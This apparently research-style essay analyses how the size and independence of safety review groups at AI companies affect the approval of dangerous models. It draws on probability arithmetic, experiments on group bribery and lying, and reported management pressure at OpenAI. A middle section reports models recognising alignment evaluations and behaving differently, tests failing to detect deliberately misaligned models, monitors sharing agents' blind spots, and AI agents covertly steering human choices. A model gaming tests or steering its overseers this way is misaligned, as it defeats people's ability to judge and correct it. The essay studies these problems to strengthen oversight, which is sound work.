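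The same arithmetic applies to a review group. With the numbers from the nine-test example, eight approvals and one objection are 937 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. If there is a 1% chance that an executive has captured all nine reviewers, nine approvals are only 39 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. The objection is reassuring because it shows that at least one reviewer was free to object.

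A company could not simply copy the Sanhedrin's rule, because an executive who knew it would arrange for one reviewer to object. Dewan therefore limits the argument to procedures that make an objection hard to stage, for example by recording each judge's reasons and letting others examine them. The dissent report that OpenAI wants before large training runs may help find faults, but it wouldn't give the reassurance that an unprompted objection does, because somebody has to write one every time.

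### What the rules imply for OpenAI

At OpenAI, the leadership and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can refuse a release, while the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only advises. Suppose the leadership would approve 90% of dangerous models, and each of five SSC members has a 30% chance of being captured. If the committee decides by majority, it fails to stop a dangerous model 16% of the time, so about 15% of dangerous models (0.9 × 0.16) get past both. Because the SAG only advises, doubling its membership would reduce that share only if better advice led the leadership to approve fewer dangerous models. In its governance framework, OpenAI asks for the SAG's recommendations only "as available and appropriate" when the company justifies accepting a risk.

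The effect of Paul Christiano's arrival on the SSC depends on whether a release needs the committee's consent or goes ahead unless the committee halts it, which outsiders cannot tell. With three votes still making a majority, and the same 30% chance of capture for each member, the committee fails to stop a dangerous model this often:

| | 4 members | 5 members | 5 members, if the fifth cannot be captured |
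|---|---|---|---|
| Release needs three votes in favour | 8% | 16% | 8% |
| Release goes ahead unless three vote to halt it | 35% | 16% | 8% |

If a release needs the committee's consent, adding a fifth member who is as easy to capture as the others doubles the risk of subversion, and even adding one nobody can capture leaves it unchanged. If the committee must instead vote to halt a release, the same appointment greatly reduces the risk. These figures are based only on votes, so they exclude any effect Christiano might have by persuading colleagues or noticing something they missed.

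Dividing the work by subject, as OpenAI does with biological and cyber risks, also changes the calculation. According to The Next Web, no single team there now has the whole picture. If nine specialists have vetoes, three for each of three dangers, and each can recognise a danger only in their own field, a model that is dangerous in one way faces only three informed vetoes. Each of the other six specialists still objects by chance 10% of the time, so the model gets through 0.3³ × 0.9⁶ = 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.002% if all nine could recognise the danger. But any of the nine can mistakenly object to a safe model, so the group blocks 61% of safe models. That is as many as if all nine could recognise every danger, while false approvals are only about half as common as with three reviewers. The company could avoid many of these mistaken blocks by requiring a second specialist in the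 same field to confirm an objection before it stops a release, although a captured colleague could then refuse to confirm a sound one.

OpenAI reviews models before internal deployment and again before external deployment, so the public gets more protection than the company does. If each review wrongly approves 10% of dangerous models, and the reviews' mistakes are unrelated, 1% of dangerous models reach customers. But 10% reach the company's own systems, where a model that attacks computers or evades control could already do damage. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before, rather than after, staff use a model widely. For these dangers, extra reviewers help most at the first review.

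## Whether reviewers' errors are independent

The calculation that nine reviewers with vetoes approve only 0.002% of dangerous models assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. Their mistakes are probably related at an AI company, where reviewers read the same test results, work for the same leaders and hear one another's opinions. Whatever misleads or frightens one of them is likely to affect the rest. The more closely related their mistakes are, the less a company gains by adding reviewers.

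### How correlation shrinks a group

Suppose each reviewer estimates the probability that a model will cause severe harm, and the group uses the average. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error of the average then has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With unrelated errors, it would be σ²/n. A group of n correlated reviewers is therefore only as accurate as

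n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones, which gives these values:

| Reviewers | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If the errors of any two reviewers have correlation r, a group of any size is worth at most 1/r independent reviewers. When r is 0.3, a group of nine is worth about 2.6 independent reviewers, and adding 91 more people raises that by only about 0.6. Lowering r to 0.1 in the original nine raises it by 2.4. Adding just one outsider whose errors are unrelated to everyone else's raises it by 1, as long as the group gives that person's estimate about a quarter of the weight. Nobody seems to have measured r among people who review AI models, but it could easily exceed 0.3 for colleagues who all work from one document.

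Vetoes run into a different limit. Let c be the chance that a single cause, such as a false report or a threat from the chief executive, deceives or captures every reviewer at once. If that doesn't happen, each reviewer still fails separately with probability p. The chance of a false approval is then

c + (1 − c)pⁿ,

which never falls below c. If c is 5% and p is 30%, one reviewer approves 33.5% of dangerous models, three approve 7.6% and nine approve 5.002%. Reducing c to 1% would let three reviewers reach 3.7%, which no number of reviewers could match while c stayed at 5%. And if nine reviewers with vetoes do approve a dangerous model, the shared cause is to blame more than 99.9% of the time. Anyone investigating the failure should start with what the reviewers had in common.

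### One report, many readers

The most obvious thing reviewers share is their evidence, which a few people may have put together. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low, but not negligible, risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe. The main report had four authors, and two colleagues reviewed it internally. An error that all six missed could have reached everyone who relied on the report.

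Small errors do get into such documents. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of its models automating research relied partly on a staff survey, and METR (2026), one of the four organisations in OpenAI's assessment pilot, found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR thought the survey was weak evidence anyway, because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own test results. A second reader could have caught the miscount, but confirming the conclusion took separate evidence.

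Reviewers who share a false assumption about safeguards can all make the same error. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, the filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. Any reviewer who assumed during those months that the filters covered everything was wrong, however many colleagues agreed.

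The same August report shows how much a reviewer's conclusions can depend on which version they read. In it, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR using the internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

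Anthropic left some examples out of the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version were therefore likely to trust the monitoring too much. A thousand more readers of that version would not have corrected this, but three people with the fuller text could. However, those three worked only from Anthropic's own account, so a mistake in the internal report would have misled them too. For an earlier review in 2025, METR had also received other internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic had the right to redact the October review or veto its publication, but did neither.

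METR had much wider access for two documents it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The company's reviewers could have missed this without anyone deceiving them, since people who both set a threshold and build the model may tend to read borderline evidence the same way.

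The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying that it was confidential and could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose how far they rested on redacted material. But it wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Another team might have read it differently, and outsiders can't offer a second interpretation because they can't see it.

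Even teams with separate access may share a method that doesn't work. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. If the whole field uses a flawed test, an assessor from another organisation will probably repeat the error in good faith.

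### Models that recognise a test

A test of a model's behaviour is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use, but models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee a model are weakening. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

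Suppose a test would expose 90% of misaligned models if they behaved normally, but half the time these models recognise the test and behave well. The test then exposes 45% of them. For the other 55%, every reviewer sees the same clean result, so c is at least 55% for a group that relies on this test alone. Repeating the test helps little if a model that recognises one version also recognises the next.

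How misleading the tests were depends on how much the model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, which is harder to measure than how often it suspects one. A model can suspect a test and behave as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure does not mean that the tests were misleading 96% of the time. A model that suspects tests just as often in ordinary use may also behave equally well there. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list, among the limitations of the company's assessment, the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

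There is also more direct evidence that alignment tests can miss misalignment. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A review group of any size that had only those test results could not have told the models apart either.

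### How little people read themselves

*Handoff* (Apollo Research, November 2026) describes how AI companies are passing their research work to AI agents, including the job of checking other agents. At Anthropic, agents led 26% of AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Automated monitors there flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of these, which is one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and at most about one in a million of all transcripts. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding sessions were escalated for review.

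Apollo has a stake in the subject because it works as an outside assessor, but these figures come from the companies' voluntary reports. Anthropic's cover only its most-used internal platform. People can review only a tiny share of the 50 to 100 million transcripts that agents produce each week. Fifty may be enough if the monitors pick the right ones, but Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch. Anthropic has not extensively tested the later steps, in which AI summarises the flagged transcripts and people review them.

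This matters for deployment because AI agents also help produce the evidence reviewers rely on. They create test data and environments, and they filter, summarise and analyse the results. Members of a review group may think they are checking one another when they all depend on the same automated summary, and none of them will know to ask about something it leaves out.

Pistillo and colleagues found that humans still control the most consequential decisions, including whether to deploy a model, but doubt that formal authority is enough. In a trial they cite, each participant's AI agent was secretly assigned an option to favour, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. Safety executives deciding on a dangerous model would presumably take more care than these participants did. But if nine reviewers ask the same assistant for advice and usually follow it, r comes close to 1 and the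 group is worth little more than a single reviewer.

Anthropic's August risk report includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. This costs little and may catch mistakes that tired humans miss. But Claude belongs to the model family being assessed, so its review can't provide much assurance against a fault that the family shares.

### Conformity

Reviewers can begin with different views and still make the same mistake. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked groups of students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one member of each group were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the real subject answered. The real subjects went along with the majority on about 37% of those 12 trials, although roughly a quarter of them never did. People who judged the lines alone were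 wrong less than 1% of the time.

A single opponent had almost no effect on subjects' answers. Subjects erred on about 14% of trials against two opponents and about 32% against three, but larger majorities added little. Having an ally mattered more than the size of the majority. Subjects made about a quarter as many errors when one other person gave the right answer. Errors also fell when that person gave a wrong answer different from the majority's, which suggests that part of the benefit came from breaking the unanimity. When an ally joined the majority partway through, the subject's errors rose again.

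This somewhat favors larger groups. If each colleague independently has a 20% chance of objecting openly, a reviewer with doubts has at least one ally 36% of the time in a group of three and 83% of the time in a group of nine, while the pressure from the other colleagues may be about the same. The advantage shrinks if colleagues tend to object or keep quiet together.

Later experiments found Asch's conformity effect in many places, but not everywhere. Perrin and Spencer repeated his study in 1980 with British students of engineering, mathematics and chemistry, who conformed on only one of 396 trials. Bond and Smith's *Culture and Conformity* (1996) combined 133 studies from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. In Franzen and Mader's *The Power of Social Influence* (2023), Swiss students were wrong on 33% of trials, close to Asch's original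 result, and on 25% when they were paid for correct answers.

Technical reviewers may be more like Perrin and Spencer's engineers than like Asch's students. But the students were judging lines in front of strangers and had nothing to lose, whereas a reviewer may have to contradict the person who decides on their promotion. Safety evidence is also much less clear than the length of a line. When it is ambiguous, following colleagues can be sensible because they may know something, but it still makes the group's errors more correlated. If discussion raises that correlation, r, from 0.1 to 0.5, nine reviewers become equivalent to 1.8 independent ones instead of five.

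Reviewers' errors are likely to be more independent if they write down their judgments before they talk. When Asch let subjects write their answers privately, they made about a third as many errors. Lorenz and colleagues, in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), found that people who saw others' estimates of factual quantities moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group. Each reviewer could record a probability of severe harm and the reasons for it, and the chair could speak last. Discussion should still follow, since a virologist may know something that should change everyone's mind. If the company keeps the judgments from before and after the discussion, an auditor can ask why the number of objectors fell from, say, six of nine to one.

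### Independence without extra people

Giving reviewers separate evidence helps protect against a misleading report, which written judgments can't do because everyone reads the report before writing. In the earlier example, a report misleads its readers 5% of the time and reviewers otherwise fail 30% of the time. Three reviewers with vetoes who share one report approve 7.6% of dangerous models. If each works from a report by a different team, and the teams' errors are unrelated, each reviewer fails 33.5% of the time, but all three fail together only 3.8% of the time. With one shared report, even an unlimited number of reviewers would approve 5% of dangerous models.

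Getting independent evidence does not always take many people. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several vulnerabilities that their builders had missed. Government testers in Britain and the United States have also found ways past safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI after the companies gave them access to non-public versions. Because such access can expose trade secrets or help attackers, Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details only to regulators and trusted outsiders.

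Adding another executive who reads the same summary makes the group larger but doesn't make its errors more independent. The same is true of adding a second committee that sees the first one's conclusion along with the evidence, since its members know which answer their colleagues expect. Outside assessors are only partly independent, because they will share most of the company's blind spots if they run its tests. If the model can tell when it is being tested, it is more useful to add a different kind of evidence, such as records of how it behaves in real work, though monitors that miss things could distort those records too.

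A company could plant flaws in safety reports to learn how often its reviewers miss the same ones, as well as to compare groups of different sizes. American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds to see how many they notice, and Pistillo and colleagues suggest slipping deliberately flawed proposals into the decisions that companies reserve for people. They know of no published test of this kind on the people who review AI activity. If a company planted a serious flaw in each of twenty safety reports over a few years, and its nine reviewers caught each flaw either almost unanimously or not at all, it would learn that hiring a tenth was pointless. However, people pay closer attention when they suspect a test, so the reviewers would probably catch a larger share of the planted flaws than of real ones.

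## What experiments on misconduct in groups have found

If two reviewers each hold a veto and decide independently, a dangerous model that each would approve half the time should get past both only a quarter of the time. Economists and psychologists have used laboratory games to test whether people decide independently when they can earn money by doing wrong. Most of these games involve bribery or lying, and the players know which choice is honest, so the results apply more to captured reviewers than to deceived ones.

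### Two officials instead of one

Many governments and companies require at least two people to approve an important decision, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this rule on 192 participants at the University of Munich. In each of ten rounds, a briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favour, which cost the official 4 units, gave the briber 16 and took 24 from the public. Either other participants or a donation to Doctors Without Borders represented the public.

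Some bribers faced one official, and others faced two who both had to agree. If the two disagreed, they saw each other's choices and voted again. If they disagreed again, they could exchange typed messages for a minute. If they still couldn't agree, the deal fell through, so each official had a veto.

With one official, 25% of possible deals ended in a corrupt favour. With two, the rate rose to 47% when each official received the full bribe and to 42% when they split it. If the two had each gone along 25% of the time, independently, the rate would have fallen to about 6%.

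Much of the increase came after the first vote. If the first votes had been final, 24% of deals would have succeeded with full bribes and 22% with split ones, about the same as with a single official. But when the two officials disagreed at first, they ended up making the corrupt choice 73% of the time with full bribes and 53% with split ones, even though the official who wanted to refuse could always have blocked the deal.

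The officials' messages to each other may explain this result. Of the 132 statements Schikora identified in them, 56% argued about how to earn more from the briber and only 12% mentioned the harm to others. When somebody raised the harm, a colleague answered with an argument about profit more than three-quarters of the time, and 82% of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal. Some officials also argued for refusing a small bribe so that the briber would offer more next time. A reviewer at an AI company could similarly use a veto to bargain for something in return for approval.

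This experiment included only 28 pairs of officials. It counted a deal as corrupt only if the officials returned the favour, and an official who took the bribe and did nothing earned more in that round. Pairs may therefore have been better than individuals at keeping a profitable relationship going, rather than less concerned about the public. That would still be worrying for a review group, since reviewers and executives deal with each other over many releases.

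### Why other bribery experiments disagree

Frank, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, also found that groups were more corrupt than individuals. They put both bribers and officials in groups of three and let the members of each group talk. Their published data cover 504 students at the universities of Kassel in Germany and Nankai in China. Groups offered and accepted more bribes in both countries, except that German women were less corrupt in groups than alone.

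Two other experiments gave better results for the four-eyes principle. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, required two bribers to agree before they could pay a single official. This made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that the rule significantly reduced corruption by making the deal more uncertain. The benefit disappeared when the briber could use a go-between who knew the lowest bribe the official would take. An executive who has worked with the reviewers for years may know the least each would accept without a go-between.

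Communication probably explains part of the disagreement. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's bribers could not talk to each other, whereas the groups in the experiments by Schikora and by Frank and colleagues could. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, tested this directly with 177 people at the University of Passau, most of them students. Two officials both had to accept a bribe, and in half of the experiment they could chat for 30 seconds first:

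| | Without chat | With chat |
|---|---|---|
| Individual officials who accepted | 50% | 52% |
| Both accepted | 25% | 41% |
| Both refused | 25% | 38% |
| They disagreed | 50% | 21% |

Without chat, each official accepted the bribe half the time and both accepted a quarter of the time, as the formula for independent vetoes predicts. Chatting hardly changed how often individuals accepted, but it raised the correlation between their decisions from about zero to about 0.6. Both officials in a pair refused together more often, which didn't help the public because one refusal is enough to stop a deal. More bribes succeeded because far fewer dishonest officials were paired with an honest one who blocked the deal.

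This is weak evidence, because Horten's study was a student seminar paper, the players earned snacks, and the harm from each corrupt deal was that the experimenter tore up a blank sheet of paper. But the result is consistent with the larger experiments, and it gives a company another reason to collect reviewers' written judgments before they meet. The company would also have to let a written objection stand unless new evidence resolved it. Unlike reviewers, the players in these games had no evidence to share, so talking could only help them persuade each other or coordinate.

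### Lying together

In an experiment by Weisel and Shalvi (2015), two people rolled dice in private, one after the other, and earned money only if they reported the same number. Honest pairs would match one time in six. According to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, the results were far from what honest reporting would produce, and further from it than when people played only for themselves. A later team repeated the experiment and found a similar but smaller effect.

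The second player could always get the money by copying the first player's number, so one dishonest person was enough to produce a match. But the first player could increase the payout by reporting a six, which paid the most. Neither had to suggest cheating aloud. Members of a review group could cooperate in the same unspoken way if one writes a reassuring summary and another signs it without checking.

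*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 34 studies of this kind, with 10,923 participants and 21 different games. The average was about 36% on a scale from 0% (honest reporting) to 100% (every group lying as profitably as it could). People lied more when their partners lied, and more as a game went on. If reviewers behave similarly, a group that accepts one weak safety case may accept the next more readily.

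Groups that made one joint decision scored 45% on this scale, while groups whose members reported separately and at the same time scored 25%. This also favours separate judgments, but the games differed in other ways. For example, experimenters misled participants in 70% of the separate-report treatments and only 23% of the joint ones. Leib and colleagues found less lying where experimenters used deception.

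Leib and colleagues tested a theory that larger groups lie more because more people benefit, and the data did not support it. However, the data provide little evidence about large groups, because the average group had 2.4 members and 79 of the 123 experimental treatments used pairs.

The most direct test of group size came later, in *Honesty of Groups* (Muehlheusser, Promann and colleagues, 2024), which put 1,677 adults in Britain and the United States into 447 groups of two to five. Each group watched a video of a die roll, then talked by video chat to agree on a number to report. Each member earned 50 pence per point for reports up to five, and nothing for a six. The researchers counted lies among the 363 groups that could gain by lying and reached an agreement.

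The second column of the table gives their results. The other two columns are simple calculations that start from the 16% of pairs that lied. One assumes that a group lies only if every member is independently willing to, and the other that a single willing member can always persuade the rest to lie.

| Group size | Groups that lied | If all had to be willing | If one willing member was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
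| 2 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 27% | 6% | 23% |
| 4 | 36% | 3% | 29% |
| 5 | 38% | 1% | 35% |

The rules required groups to decide unanimously, but the results only roughly resemble those of a group in which any one member can approve. Groups also lied more often with each additional member who had cheated in a separate, individual task, so one member's bad influence can't fully explain the results. The difference between groups of four and five was too small to show that lying was still increasing with group size.

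Honesty was harder in this game than it would be for a reviewer with a veto. A group that did not agree within ten minutes earned nothing, so an honest member could not secure the honest payment by holding out. In a safety review, one veto leaves the model unreleased, which is the outcome the objector wants. But a veto can still cost every reviewer money if they all own shares in the company.

A group's composition mattered at least as much as its size. All-male groups lied 50% of the time, compared with 19% for groups with exactly one woman. Adding more women made no consistent further difference. There were only about 20 to 30 groups of each composition, so it would be rash to design a safety committee around this result.

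Groups sometimes behave no worse than individuals. According to Muehlheusser and colleagues, Kocher, Schudy and Spantig (2018) found more lying in groups of three than among individuals when the lies cost only the experimenter. Castillo, Choo and Grimm (2022) used the same design but had the lies cost a charity instead, and found no difference between groups and individuals. A dangerous AI model would also harm outsiders, so the second experiment may be the better comparison.

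### Sharing the blame

People may find it easier to do wrong in a group because the outcome doesn't seem to depend on them. Muehlheusser and colleagues cite an experiment by Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) that built on an earlier one in which people could take money in exchange for a mouse's death. More people chose the unethical option in groups of eight, where nobody could be sure that their own choice would decide the outcome, than when they decided alone. The result also held when the choice was about donations instead of mice.

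Not being pivotal can't be the only reason, though. *Easier Together* (Verbel, 2024) compared two games with identical payoffs. In one, a citizen offered an official a bribe. If the official accepted, they each gained 20 units and a third person lost 40. In the other, the official could produce the same gains and losses alone by embezzling. Officials were 9 percentage points more likely to accept the bribe than to embezzle, even though their decision settled the outcome in both games.

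Verbel attributes the difference to shared responsibility, but officials may also have wanted to avoid disappointing the citizen who made the offer. Either explanation could apply to a reviewer, who need only agree when an executive proposes releasing a doubtful model.

Theorists disagree about whether blame-sharing makes larger groups behave worse. Maaser and Stratmann (2021), in *Costly Voting in Weighted Committees*, describe two earlier models. In Huck and Konrad's model, everyone profits from an immoral decision but only those who vote for it feel guilty, so each member would like to vote no and let the others pass it. Under majority rule, larger groups pass it less often. In the model of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, each supporter feels less guilty when there are more supporters, so immoral decisions can be common even if they need a large majority.

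In their own experiment, Maaser and Stratmann had committees of five decide by majority whether to deceive another participant for money. In some committees, each member had one vote. In others, two members had two votes each, or one member had three. The same people were nearly nine percentage points more likely to vote for deception with two votes than with one in the same committee, and six points more likely with three. A member with more votes has less reason to hope that the deception will pass without their support.

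The committees with equal votes chose deception most often. Maaser and Stratmann suggest that people feel less guilty when everyone around them has the same influence. This slightly favours making one member of a review group visibly more responsible than the rest. It doesn't support letting the chair decide alone, as the chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can, because nobody in these committees had enough votes to do that.

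Chen, Jiang and Villeval (2015), in *The Tragedy of Corruption*, compared groups of 10 and 20 players, half of them officials. Each official dealt separately with one firm, but if too many took bribes, all the officials risked losing most of their earnings for that round. The corruption rate was lowest (31%) in the smaller groups with a 60% risk of this penalty, and highest (47%) in the larger groups with a 20% risk. Group size mattered mainly when the risk was high. An official in a smaller group is more likely to be the one whose bribe exposes everyone to the penalty, which may have made officials in those groups more careful. However, the officials never had to approve anything together, so the experiment resembles a department of inspectors more than a committee.

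Suspicion can also help a group. In *Corruption in Committees* (Dillon, Morton and Tyran, 2015), committee members who knew little could abstain and leave the decision to the experts. They abstained significantly less often when the experts might be corrupt. The extra votes improved the committee's decisions when corrupt experts were unlikely, but could not make up for the loss of honest expertise when corrupt experts were likely. Reviewers who are a little wary of the specialists may therefore protect a company better than those who trust them completely.

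### Whether more witnesses means more reports

The case for larger groups also relies on somebody speaking up. In the earlier calculation, twenty insiders were much more likely than three to expose a bad approval, but this assumed that each person's chance of speaking up stays the same as the group grows, when it probably falls.

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled a group in which everyone benefits if at least one person acts, but whoever acts pays a cost. Maaser and Stratmann give the example of witnesses to a crime who all want somebody to call the police. Suppose a report is worth b to each of n witnesses and costs the person who makes it c. If each stays silent with probability s, one more report changes the outcome only when all the others are silent, which happens with probability sⁿ⁻¹. Witnesses are willing to do either when c = b × sⁿ⁻¹, so

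s = (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)).

If reporting costs a fifth of what it is worth to each witness, the model gives these results:

| Witnesses | Chance that each one reports | Chance that anyone reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 96% |
| 3 | 55% | 91% |
| 5 | 33% | 87% |
| 20 | 8% | 82% |

In this model, adding witnesses makes a report less likely. Reducing what a witness loses by reporting makes one more likely, and halving that loss raises the chance that anyone in a group of five reports from 87% to 94%. If witnesses would lose more by reporting than they would gain, as an employee who expects to be fired might, nobody reports at any group size.

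Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested the model in the laboratory with groups of several sizes. Individuals acted less often in larger groups, as the model predicts, but larger groups were also less likely to have nobody act, which is the opposite of what it predicts. Adding witnesses therefore still helped, though by less than if each person had stayed as willing to act as in a smaller group.

The result of an older experiment fell between these two. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure in a nearby room. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought they were the only witness had gone for help, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other witness and 31% of those who thought there were four. If real groups of one, two and five had acted independently at those rates, the extra witnesses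 would have made almost no difference, because somebody would have gone for help 85%, 86% and 84% of the time.

Neither experiment involved reporting an employer. A reviewer who exposes a bad approval may lose their career, a far greater risk than the little embarrassment a student risks by fetching help. But a reviewer, unlike a bystander, has an assigned duty to object, and a company can make that duty clearer by naming the person responsible for each danger.

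### From students to safety reviewers

Participants in these games played for small sums, about €14 on average in Schikora's experiment and about £5.55 in Muehlheusser and colleagues'. AI reviewers could gain much more from an approval, but the approval could also do far more harm. Leib and colleagues found that groups lied more when the rewards were higher and less when the lies hurt third parties, so it is hard to say whether higher stakes would make a real review group lie more or less. They also found less lying in field studies than in laboratories, perhaps because people who sign up for paid experiments care more about the money.

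Most players were also anonymous to one another and would never have to defend their choices. Reviewers know their colleagues and may have to explain an approval to a regulator or a court years later. This should make them more careful about obvious misconduct, but it could also make refusing a colleague harder than refusing a stranger was for Schikora's officials, who gave in over chat.

Some evidence suggests that these games capture real behaviour. Muehlheusser and colleagues cite several studies in which people who lied about die rolls also tended to behave dishonestly outside the laboratory. They also cite estimates by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners that groups of three or more commit 38% of corporate frauds, pairs 20% and individuals 42%. Real groups, then, do agree to break rules. But these figures leave out every fraud that failed because somebody refused to join in,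 and an extra reviewer is supposed to provide that refusal.

The experiments are least informative about the group sizes that matter most to an AI company. Many compare one person with two or three, and the best study of size includes no group larger than five. A second approver who can be persuaded may add little protection or even reduce it, but that doesn't mean fifty reviewers would be worse than five, since fifty people could not reach an agreement in a minute of private chat.

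## How management pressure has acted on safety reviews at AI companies

Several safety reviews at AI companies have become public since 2022 through journalists, former employees, a court case and the companies' own reports. Nearly all of them took place at OpenAI. Only some of the reviews withstood pressure from management. The number of reviewers is rarely disclosed, so these cases are better evidence of how managers put pressure on a review than of which group size resists it best.

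### Approvals that the safety board had not given

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve new models before release. Neither company appears to have said how many people sat on it. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without first getting the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test used any OpenAI model, then said that the test had included some results from an early GPT-4 and that the board had approved this only afterwards.

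Board members find it harder to refuse approval after a launch, when refusing means telling two companies that they have already exposed the public to an unsafe model, than before it, when refusing only delays the launch. Extra members would not have prevented the test, because nobody asked the board in time.

Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), reports that in the same winter Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one. The directors also learned of the India test from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway, not from management. Hagey also reports that in 2023 Altman told the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from the joint board's review.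 When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer said he had given no such advice.

Much of this comes from people who later fell out with Altman. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after the dispute, wrote in The Economist in 2024 that they did not accept claims about events at the company made by two former directors, including Toner. Altman may also have made an honest mistake about what the joint board had approved. But OpenAI had nine directors that winter, and the error was discovered because one of them asked for proof. With more directors, it is more likely that one will check, but also easier for the rest to assume that someone else has.

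In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors used their strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune (2025) attributes the decision to concerns about his leadership and communication with the board, particularly on AI safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust and not a concern about product safety. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The employees knew far more about OpenAI's models than the public did, but they also held shares whose value was at risk. Hundreds of insiders can therefore add to the pressure on a board instead of helping it resist.

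### A week to test GPT-4o

In spring 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness team had to test GPT-4o under a new procedure before a launch in May. The team supplied evidence but could not itself block the release. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had felt pressure to hurry and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A team member told the newspaper that the team had squeezed the tests into one week, which was enough time to complete them but not a good way to work. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

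The Wall Street Journal gave a harsher account in September 2024, reporting that the testers had nine days, worked up to 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. Its sources said that a further analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasiveness. The company's published safety report rated that risk as medium, a level at which its rules allowed release. So the hurry may not have changed the decision, but the leaders made it before they had reliable evidence that it was right.

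A larger team might have helped here. If the tests take 90 days of work, ten testers need nine days and fifteen need six, which leaves three days for checking the results. But this works only if the tests can be divided, and new testers take time to train. Adding people to the group that reads the results would have helped much less, since every reader would have received the same unchecked numbers.

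An executive can weaken a safety review by setting a short deadline, without bribing or threatening anybody. Even honest testers may report fewer problems when they have less time to look. A company could reduce this risk by setting a minimum testing period and letting the testers extend it, so that a late model delays the launch instead of shortening the tests.

### Testers' doubts and users' approval

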